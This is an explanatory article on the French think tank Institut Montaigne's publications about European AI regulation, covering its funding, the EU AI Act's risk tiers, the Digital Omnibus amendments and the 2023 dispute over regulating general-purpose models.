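# Institut Montaigne on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation, 2020–2024

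## The think tank, its publications and the law they discuss

Institut Montaigne is a French think tank that publishes research and proposals on public policy. Between March 2020 and January 2024 it issued several texts on how Europe and France should govern artificial intelligence (AI). In the same years the European Union wrote the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its general law on AI, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm.

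### Who funds the institute

Claude Bébéar, who built the insurer AXA into a global company, founded Institut Montaigne in 2000. According to the institute's *Business Review 2023* (2023), he believed public policy should not be left to professional politicians alone and wanted businesses to pay for independent analysis of it.

Institut Montaigne is still privately funded. Its *Membership* page lists annual fees of €21,000 for companies with a turnover below €150 million, €37,000 for those between €150 million and €760 million, and €68,000 for larger ones. Companies can subtract 60% of the fee from their French corporate tax, so the top rate costs a large firm €27,200 and the French treasury pays the other €40,800. The institute has more than 200 members, including individual donors, and allows no contribution above 1.2% of its budget. In a March 2020 press release, Institut Montaigne (2020)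 gave a slightly higher limit of 1.5% of an annual budget of about €5.9 million, or roughly €88,500.

The institute presents this cap as a guarantee of its independence. In its ethics charter, the *Charte éthique* (2023), it also declares that it takes no commissions and represents no private economic interest. Contributors must declare their other affiliations every year, and staff must report possible conflicts of interest to the general management. A cap of this kind protects a think tank against one dominant donor but not against an interest that most donors share, and companies that build or buy AI systems share an interest in rules that are cheap to follow.

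The April 2026 membership list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, which all develop AI systems. It also includes banks, insurers and a temporary-work agency, which are likely users of such systems, and firms such as Deloitte, KPMG and SGS, which can earn money by helping others comply or by inspecting them. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of large AI models, is not on the list. Because the list postdates the texts on the AI Act, it does not show who was paying in 2020 or 2023. The evidence of corporate involvement is firmer for the institute's 2020 report on algorithmic bias. Its working group included academics and staff of Microsoft, IBM, Uber and AXA, and one of the group's two chairs was a senior executive of the IT services company Capgemini.

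These companies do not all want the same AI law. Developers of large models would generally prefer the duties to fall on the businesses that apply the models, while those businesses would prefer the duties to fall on the developers. So the funding does not predict the institute's position on any given rule, but it is a reason to ask which members a proposal would help or hurt. A critical study by Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, examines the ten biggest French think tanks by budget and their ties to officials and business. It places Institut Montaigne among the foundations independent of political parties. That classification does not settle whether the institute is independent of companies, which is harder to establish.

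### What it published on European AI rules

The institute publishes in several formats, which carry different weight. A report is the work of a group seeking long-term solutions. An action note (*note d'action*) gives public and private decision-makers operational recommendations on one issue. Op-eds appear on the institute's online platform, Expressions. The institute warns in *Les contributeurs extérieurs* that outside contributors to the platform speak only for themselves.

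Its main texts on the subject, in order, are these:

- **March 2020, report.** Perelmuter (2020), in *Algorithmes*, dealt with discrimination by algorithms and ways to test for it. Tanya Perelmuter, of the Abeona foundation, was lead rapporteur for the working group.
- **22 April 2021, op-ed.** Rignell and Wright (2021), in *The EU Must Do More to Foster Trust in AI*, responded to the proposal for the AI Act in the week of its publication.
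- **27 August 2021, op-ed.** Rignell (2021), in *On the European Path to Artificial Intelligence*, discussed trustworthy AI as an opportunity for Europe.
- **April 2023, action note.** In Institut Montaigne's *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI*, Milo Rignell made the case for French and European investment in AI safety.
- **28 July 2023, op-ed.** Rignell, in *AI*, compared how the United States, China, Britain and France were balancing technological ambition against safety.
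- **January 2024, action note.** In Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024), Rignell proposed a French public authority able to evaluate advanced AI systems.

Rignell wrote or co-wrote five of the six texts, so they largely reflect one person's thinking. In the July 2023 op-ed, however, he refers to the April action note's proposals as the institute's recommendations. He joined the institute in 2018 as chief of staff to its director and later led its work on AI and digital policy. His profile page, Institut Montaigne's *Milo Rignell*, still lists him as a fellow and gives his current job as head of operations at LightOn, a French AI company.

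Institut Montaigne's article *Digital Services Act* applied the bias report's findings to a different EU law, which covers online platforms.

The institute seems to have published no separate text on any of three important moments in the making of the AI Act: the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, the dispute among governments in November 2023 over general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), and the final votes of 2024. It did mention the White Paper in passing. The press release for the bias report opens with the Commission's AI strategy of that February, and in July 2023 Rignell cited the White Paper as evidence that the EU had been alone in its early push for regulation. The evidence on the other two is thinner, because the list of articles on Rignell's English profile page ends in July 2023. In the January 2024 action note, published a few weeks after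 the negotiators reached their deal, Rignell treats the main lines of the law as settled. The institute's view of the November dispute has to be inferred from the action notes published before and after it.

### From White Paper to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can formally propose most EU laws, published its *Livre blanc sur l'intelligence artificielle* on 19 February 2020. A white paper has no legal force; it sets out options and invites comment. The first half of this one, "excellence", proposed more research, skills and investment, with a target of over €20 billion a year from public and private sources combined. The second half, "trust", outlined a future law.

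That outline divided AI systems into high-risk systems and all others. A system would count as high-risk if it served a sector where serious harm was likely, such as health care, transport or energy, and its particular use in that sector was also dangerous. Appointment-booking software in a hospital would meet the first condition but not the second. The Commission also wanted to treat a few uses, including recruitment, as high-risk in every sector. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and pass a check before sale. For all other systems, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label.

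In April 2021 the Commission turned the outline into a legislative proposal. The proposal replaced the two-part test with a list of sensitive uses, and added a class of banned practices above the high-risk class and a class with light disclosure duties below it. Such a law needs the approval of both the Council, where member states' governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023.

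The Parliament and the Council then entered a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which they settle a common text with the Commission's help. Both must still approve the text in a formal vote.

The talks nearly failed over general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had not covered. They stalled on 10 November 2023, with Germany, France and Italy on one side, according to Bareis (2023) in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*. Negotiators reached a political deal in December, in a final session that lasted 37 hours (Agence Europe, 2024). Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Radel-Cormann (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council followed in May, and the Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July.

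The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but organisations have to comply with it in stages, as Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament adopted its first-reading position on that law on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

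### How the risk tiers work

According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), the Act aims both to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation. The tiers reconcile these aims by putting heavy duties on a limited set of uses and leaving most others alone. For example, if a company sells software for ranking job applications, the law calls that company the provider and the employer who uses the software the deployer.

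The provider first has to check whether the Act bans the product. The 2021 proposal, as Rignell and Wright summarised it, banned manipulation of behaviour, "social scoring" by governments and, with exceptions for serious crime, real-time facial recognition. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), has a longer list of bans. It includes systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that scored candidates on their facial expressions of emotion during a video interview would probably be banned. Software that ranks written applications is not on the list.

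The next question is whether the tool is high-risk. An annex to the Act lists the sensitive areas, including employment, and mentions systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common file format, are exempt from the high-risk category. The exemption does not apply to any system in a listed area that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to assess things such as their performance at work. The tool is high-risk because ranking applicants is profiling.

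An example from Perelmuter's report shows the reason for this strictness. Suppose a recruitment algorithm is trained on data about the people who now hold a job, and 90% of them are men. It may then rate women as unsuited to the job and recommend fewer of them. Deleting the candidate's sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can reveal it. The institute's press release gives the example of online purchases of women's care products. A widely sold tool can repeat this error across thousands of vacancies, many more than a prejudiced recruiter at one employer would affect, and rejected applicants will rarely find out why they were turned down.

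Before selling the tool, the provider must do the following:

- run a risk-management process that continues for as long as the tool is in use;
- check that the training data are relevant and representative, and look for biases in them;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs of the tool's operation;
- give employers instructions that state what the tool can do and where it fails;
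- design it so that a person can oversee it and override its results;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

To find bias in the data, a provider may need to know the characteristics that anti-discrimination law requires employers to ignore. The Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to use especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Perelmuter's working group had asked for similar permission in 2020.

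The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets all these requirements. For recruitment tools, no outside body has to examine the product before it goes on sale. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

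Employers, for their part, must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell their workers' representatives and the applicants that they are using it.

A chatbot on the same employer's careers page, which answers questions about office locations and holiday allowance, is subject to far lighter rules. Its provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. The spam filter on the recruiter's mailbox is in the lowest tier, and the Act imposes no product requirements on it. IRIS's *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe’s catch-up?* (2023), an interview with the economist Rémi Bourgeot, uses spam filters as the example of a harmless system. The tier depends on how a system is used, not on how advanced the technology is. If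 the employer's supplier adapted the filter to also discard weak job applications, the filter would be selecting candidates, and the supplier would have the same duties as the maker of the ranking tool.

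## Trustworthy AI as Europe's competitive advantage

Institut Montaigne's publications made an economic as well as an ethical case for trustworthy AI. They argued that Europe has less money and computing power for AI than the United States or China, but can offer systems that customers have good reason to trust. The approach they recommended changed over three years. The 2020 working group opposed a general law on algorithmic bias, the 2021 op-eds accepted the Commission's proposed regulation with reservations, and the April 2023 action note combined regulation with public investment.

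### Bias testing without a general law

The bias report came out on 10 March 2020, three weeks after the White Paper. In its press release, Institut Montaigne called the fight against algorithmic bias a precondition for an ethical and effective European AI. The working group's chairs, Anne Bouverot and Thierry Delaporte, also argued on commercial grounds that AI could not develop in France and Europe if it carried massive discrimination.

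The group ruled out a law on bias for every sector, because existing anti-discrimination law already applies to algorithms. It also ruled out state checks of every algorithm, because experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had shown that companies use personal data too widely for an authority to inspect each use beforehand.

Its main alternative was for developers and buyers to test algorithms for bias, much as drug makers test medicines for side effects, and to accept the cost. The state could assemble suitable test data where this was hard to do.

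The group proposed "active fairness", which means collecting data on protected characteristics, such as sex, age or religion, in order to test that the results do not depend on them. Under its strict conditions, a third party would collect the data only for the test and only from a sample of users, after declaring an impact assessment to the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

The group also wanted more diverse design teams and stricter duties for "high-impact" algorithms. An algorithm counts as high-impact if its decisions deny people essential services, endanger their safety or restrict their fundamental rights. Its operators would have to be open about the data it uses and the objectives they set for it, and people could appeal against its decisions.

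The White Paper defined high risk mainly by sector, while the group looked only at consequences. The group would probably have counted an algorithm that refuses people a bank account as high-impact, although finance was not among the Commission's example sectors. The Commission favoured a single law with a check before sale, while the group preferred good practice, existing law and case-by-case additions to sectoral laws. A right of appeal helps a person after a bad decision, whereas a check before sale can keep a faulty tool off the market, at a higher cost to its maker. The EU chose the Commission's method, but its final list of high-risk uses includes access to essential services.

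### Public trust and the GDPR precedent

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Rignell and Wright welcomed its ambition but warned that developers might find the rules too constraining and launch their projects in the United States. They added that rules alone would not make people trust AI, because people also need to understand what it can and cannot do.

They put the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems at 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever was higher. This was right for most of those rules, but the Commission's proposal set a higher ceiling of 6% or €30 million for banned practices and breaches of the data-quality rules. The institute's April 2023 note gives the 6% figure. The final Act raised the ceiling to 7% for banned practices and lowered it to 3% for most other breaches.

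Their remedy for distrust was public education. Finland had launched an online AI course in May 2018 and had since trained well over 1% of its population. In late 2019, President Emmanuel Macron made 1% a national objective for France. Institut Montaigne had a stake in this idea because in April 2020 it had launched Destination AI, a free introductory course of four to five hours, with the training company OpenClassrooms, the Abeona foundation and more than 80 other organisations. By April 2021, over 150,000 people had taken the course, about 0.2% of the French population, so it alone had met less than a quarter of the objective.

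Education does not necessarily increase trust. Rignell and Wright expected it to make people scrutinise AI more closely as well as adopt it faster. Someone who learns how a recruitment tool can discriminate may reasonably trust it less. Better-informed customers would help European companies only if their systems were better.

In August 2021, Rignell also argued that the EU, which had been early with the GDPR, could again gain a first-mover advantage and export its rules. Global companies might apply them everywhere, or other countries might copy them. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect.

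Rignell acknowledged that Europe was far behind. At NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI research conference, 18 of the 25 institutions with the most accepted papers were American. He ranked Europe second and named Inria, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Oxford, though of these only Inria, a French institute, is in the EU. No European company made the list. Europe trained nearly 20% of the best AI researchers, but more than half of them left the continent after their studies. The United States also trained about 20%, but 60% of the best researchers worked there.

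Computing power was a further problem. In two years, OpenAI's GPT language models had grown from 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to nearly 175 billion. The computing power to train the largest one cost an estimated $10 million.

### Specialising in safety

In Institut Montaigne's April 2023 action note, Rignell drew on these observations to recommend that Europe specialise in safe and trustworthy AI, which he called its "best differentiation strategy". Private investment in AI in 2021 had reached $52.9 billion in the United States and $17.2 billion in China, against $6.4 billion in the EU. He argued that Europe would struggle to close such a gap by following the same path, even with political will and substantial public money.

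The strategy assumes that unreliability keeps AI out of markets it could otherwise enter. An aircraft maker cannot let an AI system fly a plane if nobody can predict what the system will do in unusual conditions. According to the note, only 10 to 15% of industrial companies had managed to deploy AI at industrial scale. Chatbots were also unreliable, because they invented facts, and larger models were not reliably more truthful. Rignell concluded that progress on safety needed new ideas more than extra chips or data. Europe's shortage of both would then matter less, and Europe could draw on its mathematicians and the safety engineers at companies such as Thales and Siemens.

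However, American laboratories were already working on the same problems. The note's examples of ways to make models follow human preferences include OpenAI's use of human ratings and Anthropic's list of written principles. A European developer specialising in safety would therefore have faced the same well-funded rivals as any other.

Six of the note's ten recommendations concern research and funding:

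| Recommendation | Money proposed |
|---|---|
| 1. Invite leading AI researchers to France through an appeal at the highest level of government | None specified |
| 2. Start an advanced research project on safe general-purpose AI | Up to €100 million at first, from a French innovation fund |
| 3. Create a research hub on how to identify human preferences and build them into AI systems | €50 million to €100 million |
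| 4. Make trustworthy AI a European "flagship" research programme, relax the state aid rules for it, or both | About €1 billion for a flagship, over some ten years |
| 5. Develop two benchmarks, one for the general performance of AI systems and one for their trustworthiness | €1 million |
| 6. Fund AI courses only if they include a module on safety | A condition on existing funds of over €750 million |

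The research project was the most ambitious of these. Rignell modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives small teams money and freedom to pursue risky ideas. The state would select managers regardless of nationality, and they would be independent of politicians. France had already spent nearly €100 million on a similar programme for AI in critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. The new project would do the same for general-purpose AI and create one or two companies able to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

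€100 million was very little for that purpose, about 0.2% of American private investment in AI in 2021. Rignell meant it as a starting sum and expected the project to also raise philanthropic, commercial and European money. The purpose was also in tension with the first recommendation, that France tell researchers it did not want to push raw performance beyond the state of the art. A company that respects that limit can still compete, but it has to keep matching rivals that do not.

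The note also gives a reason to doubt that trustworthiness alone will win buyers. Rignell wrote that safe models are at a natural disadvantage in a competitive market because they cost more and take longer to develop. If buyers paid enough extra for safety, this disadvantage would disappear without a law. His argument therefore depended on regulation to stop less careful competitors from undercutting safe ones, and he recommended extending the AI Act to general-purpose models.

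### Do the rules attract business or deter it?

The economic case for the rules starts with buyers' difficulty in judging AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so it can be hard to tell whether a job applicant was treated unfairly. An employer choosing between two recruitment tools has the same difficulty. If neither seller can prove that its tool is fair, the employer may pick the cheaper one or buy nothing. A check that buyers trust would let the seller of the fairer tool charge more for it.

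Companies' opinions give this argument some support. In Institut Montaigne's *Normes européennes* (2026), an action note on EU rules in general, François Chimits and Jeanne Lebaudy report on a consultation of more than a hundred companies and experts. The AI Act was among the nine laws and policies that drew the most comments. Respondents considered it good for standardisation and innovation, but found the rules for high-risk systems hard to implement in the short term. They said the GDPR had strengthened consumer confidence but was excessive for small firms. None asked for a rule they had criticised to be repealed. Some companies even wanted to keep rules that others found burdensome, because they had already paid to comply or because strict rules suited their position in the market.

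The same consultation's headline figure was less favourable, with 72% of nearly 300 responses describing a rule as a brake on business and 28% describing one as beneficial. This figure is weak evidence about the AI Act, because the responses covered more than 140 sets of rules. The questions also skewed the result towards complaints, because the institute asked each respondent for three helpful rules, three harmful ones, and any that France had applied too strictly.

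The evidence from investment is also mixed. In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Yet in September, ASML led a €1.7 billion funding round for Mistral. The Act did not prevent this very large investment in a European developer, but one deal cannot show how much money would have been invested under lighter rules.

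The best evidence that the Act deters business comes from how it is being implemented. The law sets general requirements, such as a suitable level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. Without those standards, it has to work out for itself what the law requires, and a regulator may later disagree. This uncertainty affects small companies most, because they have fewer lawyers and engineers.

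The standards are very late. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025 and then by August 2025. They missed both dates. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national preparations. In 2023, Rignell counted Europe's lead in standards among its advantages but warned that the timetable was particularly short.

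Some critics think the burden would remain even with every standard in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, extending deadlines to make up for late standards would not be enough, and the EU would have to change the duties themselves.

The Act has had some influence abroad but has not matched the GDPR's success. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's, but caps fines at 30 million won (roughly €20,000). Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no fines. Canada came close to a risk-based law, but its bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Other governments have adopted the idea of sorting AI by risk more readily than the EU's penalties and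 pre-sale checks.

The other form of the Brussels effect, in which global companies apply EU rules everywhere, is harder to assess. In an April 2023 note, Rignell expected companies to do this to avoid making different products for different markets. That is plausible for a model that a company trains once and sells worldwide, but less so for a recruitment tool, which its maker can document, test and register for European customers alone.

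So far, the costs of the high-risk rules have come before most of the benefits the institute expected. Companies have been paying to prepare since 2024, but they cannot yet show customers that they meet a full set of official standards, and the law does not yet require their competitors to comply. The plan in the 2023 note also relied on a European directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

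### What the Digital Omnibus changes

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two draft laws, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025) places the AI part within a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden while keeping the highest standards. Negotiators separated the AI part and hurried it through because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They reached a deal in early May, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

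The AI Omnibus is now law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains, while the other draft was still under negotiation. Its main changes are these:

- **Later dates.** The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
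- **A narrower high-risk class for products.** AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component. Machinery leaves the full high-risk regime and will get its own AI rules.
- **Less duplication.** The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already gives equivalent protection.
- **Relief for more companies.** Some concessions for small and medium-sized firms, including simpler documentation and lower penalties, now extend to slightly larger ones.
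- **A new ban.** Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to counter bias where strictly necessary. The Omnibus also extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to the providers and users of other AI. This is close to the "active fairness" that the institute proposed in 2020, although its working group wanted an outside party to handle the data, and the Act's safeguards forbid passing the data to others.

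The change on education, by contrast, weakens the Act's requirements. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. According to the preamble, the stricter duty created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. Rignell and Wright had wanted to educate the whole public, so even the original duty covered only part of their remedy.

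Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus goes too far or not far enough. Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has merely bought time. White & Case welcomes the extra certainty for businesses but finds that the extension does not materially reduce their work. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), written about the original proposals, warned that they would introduce new inconsistencies and fall far short of real reform. According to Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the centre-right EPP group in the European Parliament welcomed the deal, while the liberal Renew group would have liked more simplification.

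By contrast, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) urged the EU not to slow down the regulation of high-risk systems. The French Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* describes the wider package as a risk to citizens' digital rights. Under the later dates, people who apply for jobs or loans will go another sixteen months without the Act's main protections against faulty software.

Institut Montaigne comes closest to commenting on the AI Omnibus in the June 2026 note, whose executive summary assesses the Commission's wider simplification programme without naming the Omnibus. Chimits and Lebaudy say the programme's structure could make it last and keep it coherent, but criticise it for proceeding partly in haste. They also report that companies want stable, coherent and proportionate rules more than deregulation. The AI Omnibus makes the Act more coherent by reducing overlaps with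 sectoral law. It did less for stability because it came into force six days before the deadline it postponed, when companies that took the original date seriously had already spent money to meet it.

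## Whether to regulate general-purpose models themselves

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses but not the rules for developers of general-purpose models, which had nearly kept the AI Act from passing in 2023. The original proposal sorted AI systems by their use, but a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 has no single use. Legislators could regulate such models regardless of what people built on them, or regulate only the resulting products. Institut Montaigne's April 2023 action note recommended regulating the models, but seven months later the French government argued for regulating only the products.

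### Why Rignell wanted rules for the models

The note's argument starts from the fact that machine-learning systems find their own patterns in examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer as ordinary software does. Their developers may not know what patterns they have found. Institut Montaigne gives the example of software for spotting malignant tumours that had learned to look for a ruler. Rulers, used to measure tumours, appeared more often beside malignant ones in the training photographs. Such software can do well in tests and then miss a cancer in a photograph without a ruler.

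Rignell saw several dangers in this way of learning:

- **Unpredictability.** Developers choose the goal and the training method, but not the behaviour that results. Some language models suddenly became able to do arithmetic once they passed a certain size.
- **Fragility.** A system can fail when conditions change slightly. A few strokes of a marker pen on a stop sign may be enough to make a car's software miss it.
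- **Opacity.** Engineers can watch a model change during training without knowing what each change does, so an error like the ruler can go unnoticed.
- **Misuse.** Software that searches for new medicines can also search for lethal molecules. Rignell compared AI with nuclear technology and noted that diverting a drug-discovery model is far easier and cheaper than hijacking a uranium enrichment plant.

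The ruler and stop sign examples are weak evidence for regulating general-purpose models, because both involve specialised systems that a law based on uses already covers, as medical devices or parts of a car. A better argument is that many companies build on the same few models, so one flaw can reach many products, not all of which the developer can foresee. Rignell concluded that safety requirements had to apply when a company designs the model, regardless of its later use.

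His seventh recommendation was to carry through a French proposal. During its presidency of the Council in the first half of 2022, France had proposed bringing general-purpose AI under the Act. The note credits France with introducing the term, although a Slovenian compromise text of November 2021 had already used it, in order to leave such systems out. Rignell attached three conditions:

1. Developers would test how many kinds of task a system can do, to establish whether it is general-purpose and whether it has high-risk uses. If a developer did not run these tests, an outside body could impose them.
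2. General-purpose systems would meet the requirements for high-risk systems as far as possible, with a risk-management process and a conformity assessment that did not depend on a particular use.
3. A developer that discovered a high-risk use after release would report it to the regulator. If a customer used the system dangerously, the developer would have to correct the problem or restrict access.

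These duties were heavy, but Rignell wanted them to apply only to a very small number of large models. They would not cover a speech-recognition system, even one used in many products, because it performs only one task.

He also wanted France and the EU to promote the rules abroad, through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council and the G20. The G20 could agree to ban AI systems that are "not aligned with human interests", perhaps by treaty. The ban was much less developed than the rest of the recommendation, since governments would first have to agree on which systems fit that description.

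### The case for regulating only applications

France, Germany and Italy made the opposing case in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, or informal position paper, which they circulated on 18 November. They supported the Act but held that it should regulate applications of AI, "not the technology as such". On this view, a model is harmless until somebody uses it. The same language model can write birthday greetings or assess loan applications, and only the second use can cause someone to lose a home. The governments also objected to writing untested rules into law and warned that unnecessary burdens would hold back European innovation.

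They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct that would require each developer to publish a model card. The card would describe what the model can and cannot do, and might include its number of parameters, intended use, studies of its biases and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code.

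There would be no penalties at first, so a developer that published no card would risk bad publicity but not a fine. The EU could introduce penalties only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke their transparency commitments and did not correct the problem.

The three governments also opposed a two-tier system with stricter rules for the most powerful models, although it would have spared smaller European developers. According to The Decoder, the governments feared that customers would trust those developers less if the code bound only the large, mostly American providers. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reports that they wanted the commitments to bind both small and large providers.

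Mistral made a similar argument for regulating products. In posts on X that November, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to programming languages, which governments do not regulate just because criminals can use them to write malware. He expected safety rules for applications to improve the models too, because companies that must sell safe products would demand better models from their suppliers. That works if buyers have the expertise to judge a model and the bargaining power to insist on changes, but a small software company buying access from OpenAI may lack both.

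Aleph Alpha, a German developer with funding from SAP and Bosch, had a similar commercial interest because any duties on models would have applied to it directly. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of the company. He adds that European industry in general lobbied hard against regulating foundation models, as general-purpose models were usually called at the time.

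### How Paris changed course and Berlin followed

France's position had changed a lot since 2022. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls the non-paper a "U-turn" by France, Germany and Italy. Negotiators had earlier agreed on stricter rules for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

The French reversal was formally smaller than it looked, but France had still retreated in substance. The 2022 proposal concerned general-purpose *systems*, such as a chatbot, and the non-paper still accepted rules for those while rejecting rules for the *models* inside them. Meyer explains that under the non-paper, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Rignell's April note could not have settled this point because it uses "AI model" and "AI system" as synonyms. But France's 2022 text would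 have put legal duties on suppliers whose general-purpose technology others could build into high-risk products, and the non-paper replaced such duties for model developers with a code.

One likely reason is that France now had a company with something to lose: Mistral, founded in 2023. Its lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until 2022. Meyer suggests that this helped the company in Paris, but the connection does not prove that Mistral wrote French policy. The government also had a broader motive. In his July 2023 op-ed, Rignell wrote that Macron's recent AI announcements suggested a "laissez-faire strategy" aimed at catching up with the leaders. They included €40 million for shared resources such as pre-trained models and databases. Rignell considered this necessary to avoid depending on a handful of American and Chinese companies, but he thought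 France had little chance of catching up and should specialise in safety.

Germany agreed with France on the principle. DailyAI quotes Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, as saying that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology to compete in the "top AI league". Euractiv (2023) reports that the opposition began in France and then gained German and Italian support. France also maintained its opposition the longest. In early December, it still wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were somewhat more flexible, according to Table.Media (2023). Spain, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, expected to bring all three governments back into line. Germany's flexibility seems to have reflected a willingness to compromise rather than a different plan.

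### The reply from Parliament and the critics

An official at the European Parliament told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". The two sides were closer on content, though. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for customers, which was what Parliament wanted in the law. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct if binding duties accompanied it. They wanted all developers to give their customers technical information, and developers of models that posed systemic risks to test and secure those models. The main dispute was over whether developers would be penalised for ignoring these duties.

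On 27 November, fourteen AI specialists criticised the French position in *Le Monde*. Their article, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), argued that the non-paper would put nearly the whole burden on companies that build products with the models. An aircraft or medical equipment maker would have to answer for a model's unreliability, although even the model's designers do not fully understand how it works. The signatories doubted that developers would follow a voluntary code, and thought that compliance with a binding law would act as a label of trust and help new European developers sell their models at home and abroad.

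The critics were right that a product maker cannot repair a defect inside a model it does not control. Their claim about trust is harder to test, but the three governments accepted part of it. They feared that customers would trust small developers less if a code did not cover them. By the same reasoning, customers might trust small developers more if a stricter law did cover them. A small developer would have to weigh this gain against the cost of complying, which takes a larger share of its budget than of Google's.

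Institut Montaigne is not known to have taken a public position on the non-paper during the dispute. Rignell's views are clearer from notes published before and after it. The April note called for binding rules for general-purpose models. The January 2024 note observed that the leading companies' own safety policies were discretionary and left unclear how much risk was acceptable. It also warned against authoritarian regulation of an emerging sector. Neither passage shows what the institute would have told the French government in November.

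### What the final Act requires

The December 2023 deal combined the two approaches. The Act imposes binding duties on model developers, as Parliament wanted, and uses a code to explain how to meet them. It also has the two tiers that the three governments had opposed.

Every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or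 video.

A model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. For a language model, engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is not so capable. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute and change the threshold.

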